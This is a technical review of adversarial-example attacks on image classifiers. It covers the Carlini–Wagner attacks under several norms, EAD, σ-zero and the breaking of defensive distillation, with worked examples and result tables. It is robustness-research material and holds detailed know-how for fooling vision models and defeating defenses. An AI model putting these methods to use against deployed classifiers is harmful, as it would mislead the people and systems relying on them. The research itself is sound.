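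Carlini and Wagner use the Adam optimizer, which adds another difficulty. Adam is a form of gradient descent with momentum that divides each coordinate's step by a running average of the size of its past gradients. After many steps with a large c, that average is large, so the smaller gradient of the distance term moves the point only slowly.

On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner ran the attack for values of c between 0.01 and 100. It rarely succeeded when c was below about 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but beyond that point the distance grew with c.

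### Why logits work better than probabilities

The softmax preserves the order of the classes, so a hinge on probabilities would describe the same change of label as a hinge on logits, but their gradients differ. The next table shows, for a two-class classifier, how fast each loss falls as the logit margin increases, at points from a confidently classified image to the far side of the boundary. The probability hinge is the amount by which the wrong class's probability falls short of 0.5.

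| Logit margin | Logit hinge | Probability hinge | Cross-entropy of the correct class | Cross-entropy of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | 1 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 1 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| just below 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The logit hinge has the same slope all the way to the boundary, so a single c can balance it against the distance term throughout. With the probability hinge, c must be around a million for the search to make progress from a margin of −14. The slope then grows about 300,000-fold by the time the search nears the boundary, where the same c overwhelms the distance term.

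Carlini and Wagner checked that real networks behave this way. They moved in a straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to its adversarial example, and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the start. When they let the search pick any c between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, the average c it chose for the probability hinge was 10⁶. For cross-entropy, they report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

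Those two values match the table's entries, at margins of about −14 and 0, for the correct class's cross-entropy, the loss that an untargeted attack tries to raise. Rony and colleagues also point out that a trained network often gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, so the cross-entropy starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search. They add that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can come to dominate the distance term. Cross-entropy toward a target class, as in the L-BFGS attack, does not start with a tiny slope, but it keeps rewarding confidence after the label has changed. The formula that Carlini and Wagner print for their cross-entropy loss does not make clear which of the two they tested.

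Rounding makes the problem worse. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, a probability of 1 − p becomes exactly 1 once p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which happens at a margin of about −17. The cross-entropy of the correct class is then exactly zero, and so is its gradient. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) tested this on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image with the logit hinge, but with a loss computed from the softmax output or the cross-entropy, it failed on the images whose cross-entropy was zero. In the instructions for the released code, *nn robust attacks*, Carlini (2016) asks users to supply the network without its softmax layer, which avoids the problem.

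Cross-entropy can also rank candidate perturbations wrongly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains this by comparing two outputs. With ten classes, the first could give the correct class probability 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each, while the second could give the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51. Only the second is a misclassification, but the first has the higher cross-entropy, 2.21 against 0.71, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose it. The logit margin always ranks a misclassification ahead of a correct classification, because its sign depends only on the predicted label. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) found an example on CIFAR-10, in which a perturbed image that the network still classified correctly had a cross-entropy of 1.196 and a misclassified version of the same image had 1.057.

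These weaknesses affect fixed-budget attacks as well. *TsallisPGD* (2026) reports that projected gradient descent with cross-entropy struggles against segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel, because the gradient concentrates on pixels where the network already gives the true class a low probability and neglects the confident ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) attributes much of the weakness of cross-entropy to floating-point underflow and rounding, and corrects for them by rescaling. Yu reports that the rescaled cross-entropy beats the Carlini–Wagner loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

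### Keeping pixels in range

Unlike the optimizer in the L-BFGS attack, Adam can't enforce the box constraint by itself, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of adding it.

The simplest way to keep pixels in the allowed range is projection, which resets any pixel that has left the range to the nearest limit after each step. A pixel that moves from 0.9 to 1.2, for example, goes back to 1. Carlini and Wagner warn that this can work badly with an optimizer that has momentum, because the reset changes the starting point of the next step in a way the optimizer's update doesn't account for.

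A second way is to clip inside the objective, so that a variable can stay at 1.2 while the network receives 1. This leaves the optimizer's variables alone, but the classification term then has a zero derivative for that pixel, because lowering the variable from 1.2 to 1.1 doesn't change the network's input. The derivative is zero even if a value of 0.8 would work better.

The third way is a change of variables. The attack optimizes a new variable w, which can take any value, and computes the image as

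x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the image is valid whatever w is. At w = 0 the pixel is 0.5, at w = 1 it is 0.88 and at w = 3 it is 0.998. The derivative of a pixel with value v with respect to w is 2v(1 − v), which shrinks toward the ends of the range but never reaches zero inside it. The full L2 attack is then

minimize ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · g(½(tanh(w) + 1)).

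A pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w. Such pixels are common, since the background of an MNIST digit is usually 0. The running example would have the same problem if its coordinates were pixels, because x₁ starts at 1. Implementations avoid this by moving pixel values very slightly away from 0 and 1 before computing the starting w. The derivative of such a pixel with respect to w is still tiny at first, but Adam's rescaling of each coordinate offsets much of that.

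### Seven losses and three box treatments

Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses with each of the three ways of handling the box constraint on 1,000 random instances, searching for the best c for every combination. They report figures only for MNIST because the losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean L2 distance for a randomly chosen target class, with the success rate where it was below 100%. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of the hinge.

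| Loss | tanh variable | Clipping | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| Hinge on the difference of probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Softplus of the difference of probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Hinge on 0.5 minus the target's probability | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
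| Hinge on the difference of logits | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Softplus of the difference of logits | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The hinge on logits did best overall, and Carlini and Wagner report a roughly threefold gap between the best and worst losses. In rows with failures, the means cover only successful attacks. The first probability hinge's mean of 3.22 is therefore over the easier 44% of cases and doesn't show that this loss found shorter perturbations.

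The paper calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses, but in its results cross-entropy changed the label every time, with distances about 20% to 27% longer than those of the logit hinge. The three losses based on plain probabilities failed on between a quarter and more than half of the cases. The loss based on the logarithm of the target's probability produced distances within 4% of the logit hinge's. This fits the slopes in the earlier table, since the logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax.

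With a good loss, the method of enforcing the box constraint mattered much less. For the logit hinge, projection did as well as the tanh change of variables or slightly better, while clipping gave distances about 20% longer. These measurements give little reason to prefer the change of variables to projection, though it is convenient because it works with any optimizer unchanged.

Carlini and Wagner also compared three optimizers: plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam was much faster. It came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases, though Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000.

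### The search for c

Because c now multiplies the loss, the aim is to find the smallest c for which the minimizer of the objective has the wrong label, as described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). Carlini and Wagner found this value by a modified binary search, which tries a smaller c after a success and a larger one after a failure. When comparing losses, they used 20 search steps of 10,000 Adam iterations each, or 200,000 iterations for each image and target class.

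Carlini and Wagner justify the rule by experiment. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the shortest one that the same attack found with any value of c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. These figures measure how much is lost by choosing c this way, not how far the result is from the true minimal distance.

The code in *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) uses a shorter search. It starts at c = 0.001, multiplies c by 10 until the attack first succeeds, and then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded, trying nine values in all. Each trial starts from the original image with a fresh optimizer. The program keeps the closest misclassified image from any iteration of any trial, so later trials can't make the result worse.

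With exact minimization, the first two values of c in the running example, 0.001 and 0.01, would fail. The third, 0.1, is just above the threshold of 0.0997 and would succeed with a perturbation of length 0.350. The other six trials, from 0.055 up to 0.0986, would all fail, and they could not improve the result because the hinge already gave the exact solution at 0.1. On a real network the extra trials are useful because gradient descent finds shorter perturbations when c is close to the smallest value that works.

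### Random restarts and whole pixel values

Even with a good c, gradient descent can settle in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore propose running the search from several random starting points near the original image, drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the variant of the ellipse that starts at (0, 0.1), if the first search settles at (0, −1), the ball has radius 1.1, and many of the new starting points would lead to the nearer boundary point at (0, 1). Restarts reduce the risk of a bad minimum but don't eliminate it, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of starting points. Carlini's code file doesn't use restarts.

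The optimizer treats pixels as continuous, but an image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner round the result to the nearest valid value. Rounding hardly mattered for older attacks, because a change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, but it can undo Carlini and Wagner's much smaller perturbations. Their mean distance of 0.17 on CIFAR-10, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each by about 0.8 of a grey level. On the ImageNet network, a distance of 0.32 spread evenly over 268,203 values changes each by about a sixth of a level, which rounding would erase completely. When rounding spoils an attack, they repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. This never failed in their experiments, and the success rates they report are for rounded images.

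### Results on undefended networks

For their main comparison, Carlini and Wagner reimplemented DeepFool and ran both attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. DeepFool has no target class, so they compared it with their own attack's result for the easiest target of each image. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so there they approximated this with the easiest of 100 random targets. Two years later, Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same network designs, an untargeted version of the Carlini–Wagner attack with nine values of c, and Foolbox's DeepFool with a limit of 100 steps. The table gives mean L2 distances, with DeepFool's success rate where it was below 100%.

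| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner (2016) | DeepFool (2016) | Carlini–Wagner (2018) | DeepFool (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.40 | 1.97 (75.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.18 (99.7%) |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.38 (98.5%) |

In the 2016 results, DeepFool's perturbations were 55% longer than the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST, five times as long on CIFAR-10 and nearly three times as long on ImageNet. Only the MNIST gap held up in 2018, when DeepFool also failed on a quarter of the images. On CIFAR-10 the gap shrank to 16%, mostly because Foolbox's DeepFool found much shorter perturbations than the 2016 reimplementation. On ImageNet, DeepFool's perturbations were the shorter ones. One difference is that the 2018 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack made a single untargeted search per image, which is often less accurate than keeping the best of 100 targeted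 searches, as Carlini and Wagner had done.

The 2016 paper also gives two different pairs of mean MNIST distances for the easiest and hardest targets. They are 1.94 and 6.03 in its comparison of losses, but 1.36 and 2.60 in its comparison with earlier attacks. The first experiment used random instances and the second used the first 1,000 test images, but the paper doesn't say whether this accounts for the difference. The 2018 result agrees with the lower figure.

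The attack's accuracy requires a great deal of computation. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their attacks typically take 10 to 100 times as long as earlier L2 and L∞ attacks. They do not give exact times, because only some of the programs were written to process many images in parallel. They consider the attacks fast enough for an attacker, since none took longer than a few minutes per image. Rony and colleagues found that the L2 attack needed an average of 54,007 gradient computations per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet, compared with 98, 25 and 41 for DeepFool. On one graphics card, a run over 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours.

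Shortening the search makes the attack much less accurate. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to save time. Rony and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with a limit of 100 iterations, using the learning rate and c that worked best for the dataset. The mean distance rose from 0.47 to 0.99. When they divided the 100 iterations among four values of c, it was 1.58.

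## Penalty attacks under the L0, L1 and L∞ norms

The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack works well with gradient descent because the squared length pulls every pixel back toward its original value, and pulls harder the further the pixel has moved. The L0, L1 and L∞ norms lack this property. The L0 norm jumps by one when a pixel changes and is otherwise flat, so its gradient gives no direction for reducing it. The L1 norm pulls every changed pixel back equally hard, but its slope flips from −1 to +1 at the original value, so gradient steps overshoot that value instead of stopping there. The L∞ norm pulls back only the pixel that has changed most. Carlini and Wagner wrote separate attacks for L0 and L∞, and *EAD* (Chen, Sharma et al., 2017) extended the L2 attack to L1.

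### L0: freezing pixels one at a time

In the running example, the attack can reach the ellipse by changing x₂ alone by 0.366 or x₁ alone by 0.732. Both perturbations have an L0 norm of 1 because the norm ignores the size of each change. The problem is therefore to choose which coordinates to change. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, which gives 2⁷⁸⁴ possible choices.

Carlini and Wagner start with every pixel free to change and remove them one by one:

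1. Run the L2 attack on the free pixels to get a perturbation δ.
2. For each free pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the classification term at x + δ. The product estimates how much that pixel's change helped to alter the label.
3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest product at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last success.

On the ellipse, the first L2 attack gives δ = (0.111, 0.332). The gradient of the margin at the end point is (2.22, 6.66), so the products of gradient and change are 0.25 for x₁ and 2.21 for x₂, and the attack freezes x₁. The second L2 attack raises x₂ by 0.366. Freezing x₂ as well would leave nothing to change, so the attack returns this one-coordinate perturbation, which is optimal. In general, the attack may change more pixels than necessary because it never releases a frozen pixel. Freezing the pixel with the smallest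 change, regardless of the gradient, gave L0 distances 1.5 times as high.

Each L2 attack starts from the previous solution, which usually needs little adjustment after one more pixel is frozen. The constant c starts at about 10⁻⁴ and doubles after each failure. With these shortcuts, the L0 attack took about as long as a single-start L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but much longer on ImageNet.

Carlini and Wagner compared their L0 attack with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which works in the opposite direction. JSMA starts with no pixels and repeatedly adds the pair whose change most favours the target class over the others. For a random target, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, while the better of two JSMA variants changed 45 and 58. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 410 pixels, under half a percent of the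 image. Carlini and Wagner counted JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image because it required too much computation, with about 2³⁶ operations per step to compare all pairs of values.

### σ-zero: a smooth count

Gradient methods for L0 no longer need a full L2 attack for every frozen pixel. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth function,

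Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack minimizes the logit hinge plus the average of these counts over all input values, with no constant c to search for. Until the label changes, the hinge usually dominates the gradient because averaging makes the count's share small. Once the label changes, only the count has a gradient. The attack rescales each gradient so that its largest entry is 1, which keeps the count's gradient from being too small.

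Minimizing the smooth count alone leaves many tiny changes, each of which still adds to the true L0 norm. After each step, σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly when the current image is misclassified and falls slightly when it is not. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the median number of changed input values was more than 3,000 out of 3,072 without this reset and 32 with the complete attack.

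Each attack had 1,000 steps in the main comparison. The next table shows the median number of changed values, with seconds per image in brackets. It compares σ-zero with the fast minimum-norm attack of Pintor and colleagues, which handles several norms, and with the Brendel–Bethge attack. The Brendel–Bethge attack follows the decision boundary, and here it started from an image that was already misclassified.

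| Network | Fast minimum-norm | Brendel–Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-robust, CIFAR-10 | 52 (0.24) | 34 (5.28) | 32 (0.43) |
| Undefended ResNet-18, ImageNet | 12 (0.73) | 7 (232) | 5 (1.18) |
| L∞-robust, ImageNet | 58 (4.28) | 31 (178) | 23 (5.72) |

σ-zero is thus slightly slower than the fast minimum-norm attack but much more accurate. Brendel–Bethge comes close to its accuracy, at more than 30 times the running time on the two ImageNet networks. σ-zero also beat fixed-budget L0 attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. These counts treat the three colour values of a pixel separately, whereas Carlini and Wagner normally count a pixel once however many of its colours change, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

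### L∞: lowering a ceiling

Carlini and Wagner first tried replacing the squared L2 norm in their objective with ‖δ‖∞, and gradient descent did very badly. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the ‖δ‖∞ term reduces only the first change. The second can then grow larger than the first, and the next step reduces the second instead.

In the running example with c = 0.2, the hinge makes the changes to x₁ and x₂ grow at rates of 0.4 and 0.8 near the start, and the L∞ norm subtracts 1 from the rate of whichever change is larger. When the change to x₂ is larger, it shrinks at 0.2 while the change to x₁ grows at 0.4. When the change to x₁ is larger, it shrinks at 0.6 while the change to x₂ grows at 0.8. The search zigzags around the line where both changes are equal, and each grows at a net rate of only 0.1. In an image with thousands of pixels, each step restrains the change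 to one pixel and lets the changes to all the others grow.

The remedy is to penalize every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

minimize c·g(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

The paper's formula omits the absolute value needed to handle negative changes. The threshold τ starts at 1, where it has no effect. Whenever the attack finds a perturbation with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer get all the changes below τ.

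On the ellipse, the smallest possible L∞ change is 0.272. The attack succeeds at τ = 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on down to 0.282, then fails at 0.254, so its answer is below 0.282 and at most 4% above the optimum. Multiplying τ by 0.9 at each step can leave a gap of up to 11%, even if every minimization is exact.

The next table gives the mean L∞ distance for the easiest, a random and the hardest target class, with success rates below 100% in brackets. The iterative gradient sign method is essentially projected gradient descent under L∞. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest radius ε that worked on each image.

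| Dataset | Target | Carlini–Wagner L∞ | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST | random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST | hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | easiest | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet | random | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) |
| ImageNet | hardest | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) |

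Carlini and Wagner write that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier ones for every norm and dataset. Under L∞, however, the iterative method's average change was 15% smaller for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, a difference of about a third of a grey level (2.0 against 2.3). Elsewhere they describe their L∞ attack more cautiously, as comparable in quality to prior work but more often successful. The results support that description, and the improvement is clearest for hard targets on ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack took about ten times as long as the iterative method.

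Carlini and Wagner also claim that flipping the lowest bit of each ImageNet pixel, a change of one grey level, is enough to produce any desired label. One grey level is about 0.004 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. This matches the average distortion for the easiest targets, but random targets needed 0.006 on average, so some images must have needed a change of more than one level.

### L1: the elastic-net attack

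EAD, short for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks, adds an L1 term to the Carlini–Wagner L2 objective:

minimize c·g(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², subject to x + δ in [0, 1]^d.

Statisticians call the combination of L1 and squared L2 penalties an elastic net and use it to select a few relevant variables from many. With β = 0, the objective reduces to that of the L2 attack. On the ellipse, the L2 solution (0.111, 0.332) has an L1 norm of 0.443. For β of about 0.30 or more, the best perturbation leaves x₁ unchanged and raises x₂ by 0.366, the smallest possible L1 change. This increases the L2 norm from 0.350 to 0.366.

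To get exact zeros in the perturbation, EAD takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective and then compares each pixel with its original value. If the difference is at most β, the pixel returns to the original value. Otherwise it moves toward the original value by β, and the attack clips it to the valid range. With β = 0.001, a pixel that started at 0.5 and is now at 0.5008 returns to 0.5, while one at 0.52 moves to 0.519. This shrinkage-thresholding step is the proximal operator of the L1 norm. Later primal-dual attacks use proximal operators for other norms.

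Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the tanh change of variables and the Adam optimizer. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 then barely changed the mean L1 distance on MNIST, from 22.46 to 22.27, whereas the same increase with the shrinkage step cut it from 22.63 to 13.56. They attribute the difference to the inefficiency of ordinary gradient steps on a function with kinks. Part of it may simply come from the amount of shrinkage, which is β times the step size in the standard method but β itself in EAD. With EAD's initial step size of 0.01, the L1 term in effect has 100 times the weight stated in the objective, so the two versions were not solving the same problem.

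The main experiments used β = 0.001 and random target classes. Of the successful images found during a run, EAD returns the one whose perturbation has the smallest combined penalty (the elastic-net rule) or the smallest L1 norm (the L1 rule).

| Attack | L1, MNIST | L1, CIFAR-10 | L1, ImageNet | L2, CIFAR-10 | L∞, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.46 | 13.62 | 232.2 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
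| Iterative gradient, L1 | 32.94 | 17.53 | 526.4 (77% success) | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 17.40 | 8.18 | 69.5 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 | 6.07 | 40.9 | 0.613 | 0.170 |

EAD more than halved the L1 distance of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and cut it by more than 80% on ImageNet. The iterative gradient method is a fairer comparison because it also targets L1, but it ran for only ten steps per trial. EAD's lower L1 distance came with larger changes to individual pixels, and on CIFAR-10 the average L∞ distance nearly quadrupled.

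EAD's perturbations also fooled other networks more often. With the confidence parameter κ set to 50, nearly 99% of the examples made on an undefended MNIST network also fooled a defensively distilled one, compared with at most 88% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested EAD on an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Its examples transferred to that network with little visible distortion, although their average L∞ distortion was high. Robustness under one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness under another.

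### How concentrated an L1 perturbation has to be

The large single-pixel changes in EAD's results might be necessary for a small L1 distance or only a by-product of the search. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied this in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* for L1 attacks with a fixed total budget. They also capped the change to any single value and enforced both limits at every step of three attacks: the L1 version of AutoAttack's projected gradient attack (APGD), the L1 version of the fast minimum-norm attack, and SLIDE, which updates only the values with the largest gradients.

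On six standard CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, each of the 18 combinations of network and attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success when the change to any input value was capped at 32/255 or less. At the tightest caps that met this threshold, the largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed values, defined as ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, APGD's perturbations with the same L1 norm had a median largest change of 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it, so the drop was not simply due to smaller perturbations overall.

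The ellipse shows why a fixed budget leaves this freedom. The shortest L1 perturbation raises x₂ by 0.366. With a cap of 0.3 on the change to each coordinate, the best perturbation is (0.2, 0.3), which has an L1 norm of 0.5. Under this cap, an attack succeeds with a budget of 0.5 but not with 0.4. The experiments fit this pattern, since doubling the budget allowed an equal or tighter cap in every combination. They measure success at a given budget, so they do not show that spreading the changes leaves the minimal L1 distance unchanged.

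The retention figures also depend on how well each attack performed without a cap. A cap only removes options, so a perfect attack could never do better with one. Yet on an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search evidently missed some successful perturbations. With a tighter cap of 4/255, APGD succeeded on 67.25% of images, which counts as 106% retention but is only 85% of its best rate.

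Results varied more on networks trained to resist attacks. On two networks trained against L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, APGD fell below 95% retention at every cap tested, while SLIDE retained at least 95% with caps of 64/255 and 4/255, respectively. An evaluation that adds such a cap also has to apply it during the search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations to 16/255 on a CIFAR-10 network, the fast minimum-norm attack succeeded on 3.8% of images, compared with 91.9% when the attack applied the cap throughout the search.

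## How the Carlini–Wagner attack broke defensive distillation and later defenses

Carlini and Wagner used their own attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method that had almost completely stopped earlier attacks. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) had proposed the method, which requires no change to a network's architecture.

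### How defensive distillation works

Distillation was originally a way of training a small network to imitate a larger one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before exponentiating:

probability of class i = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T).

T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. For the photograph with logits 5, 3 and 1, the probability of cat is 0.87 at T = 1, 0.67 at T = 2 and 0.34 at T = 100. The procedure has four steps:

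1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, again at temperature T, and keep its probabilities as soft labels. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design, the student, on the soft labels at temperature T.
4. Classify new images with the student at temperature 1.

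Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to keep the student from becoming overconfident about ambiguous images. They also expected the high temperature to make the student's output less sensitive to small changes in the input, because the derivatives of the softmax contain a factor of 1/T. They believed the student's weights would preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

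They tested the defense with JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and let it change at most 112 input values. For each network, they tried to get 100 images misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. The next table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
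| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on unperturbed images by less than 1.4 percentage points. It also raised the upper bound on the average minimal adversarial distance, measured in L0, from 1.55% to 14.08% of the input values on MNIST and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR-10.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

While the student trains, the softmax divides its logits by T, so the student must make them about T times larger to match a confident soft label. Carlini and Wagner found that the L1 norm of the logits averaged 5.8 on an undistilled network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. The logits stay this large when the temperature is set back to 1.

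The argument that a higher temperature lowers sensitivity assumes fixed logits. Even then, it can fail, because a confident classifier's probabilities barely respond to the logits at temperature 1, and raising the temperature can make them respond more. With two classes, if the wrong class's logit is 5 below the correct one's, the wrong class's probability rises at a rate of 0.0066 per unit of logit difference at T = 1 and 0.035 at T = 2.

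If the photograph's logits grow to 500, 300 and 100, the softmax gives dog a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 0, and the gradient also becomes zero. Papernot and colleagues, who used 32-bit arithmetic, found that at T = 100 the mean gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took the small gradients as evidence of a smoother model.

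The running example shows that the boundary need not move at all. Multiplying the margin by 100 gives

f(x) = 100·(x₁² + 4x₂² − 4),

which is zero on the same ellipse. At the start (1, 0.5) the margin is now −200, and an attack that follows the gradient of the computed probabilities never leaves that point. The nearest boundary point is still at distance 0.350. The logit hinge has a gradient of 100 times its former size, so the smallest c that works falls from 0.0997 to 0.000997. Carlini's program tries c = 0.001 first and would find the solution at once. DeepFool's step doesn't change either when it uses logits, because the factor of 100 cancels between the margin and its gradient.

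Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because the gradients of the softmax output were zero. In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy toward a target class would still have a slope near 1, but a program that computes the probability first loses that slope. L-BFGS stopped failing when they replaced its loss with the logit hinge, and they note that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also fix it.

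The version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used failed for the same reason. A version that uses the logits also failed, because it treats changes to all the logits as equally important, a flaw that gets worse as the logits grow. For example, it will not change a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the change also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class would still have almost no chance of being predicted.

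Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, fixed JSMA with a few small changes. They divided the logits by T, took the gradient of the softmax output, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack succeeded in 96.4% of cases and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, about a third of the 14.08% estimated from the original attack. On an undistilled network, it succeeded in 86% of cases and changed slightly more pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they tuned the attack to distilled networks.

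The fast gradient sign method also gets zero gradients at first, but dividing the logits by T does not make it succeed, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. Papernot and McDaniel had argued in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that distillation resists this attack.

### The results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner then ran their three attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks distilled at T = 100, and all three succeeded on every image. The table gives mean distances for the undistilled networks, then for the distilled ones.

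| Dataset and target class | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 → 10 | 1.36 → 1.7 | 0.13 → 0.14 |
| MNIST, random | 16 → 19 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 0.16 → 0.18 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 → 36 | 2.60 → 2.9 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 → 7.4 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.0092 → 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 → 15 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.013 → 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 → 29 | 0.51 → 0.92 | 0.019 → 0.038 |

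The L∞ distance of 0.002 is probably a misprint, since the distances for the other two kinds of target rose.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where the distances rose by 8% to 25%. On CIFAR-10 the L2 distances rose by 80% or more, so the defense may have had some effect there. But an L2 distance of 0.36 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than two grey levels, which nobody would notice.

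Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment. Against their reimplementation of JSMA, higher temperatures quickly reduced the success rate, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance on MNIST was −0.05, so raising the temperature had not moved the adversarial examples further from the original images.

Papernot and McDaniel revised the defense in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). In the revised version, the student's labels combine the original label with the teacher's uncertainty, estimated from several randomized passes through the teacher.

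### The transfer test

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an unprotected network and raised the confidence parameter κ until the distilled network misclassified them too.

They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Transfer was harder when the second network was distilled, and the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

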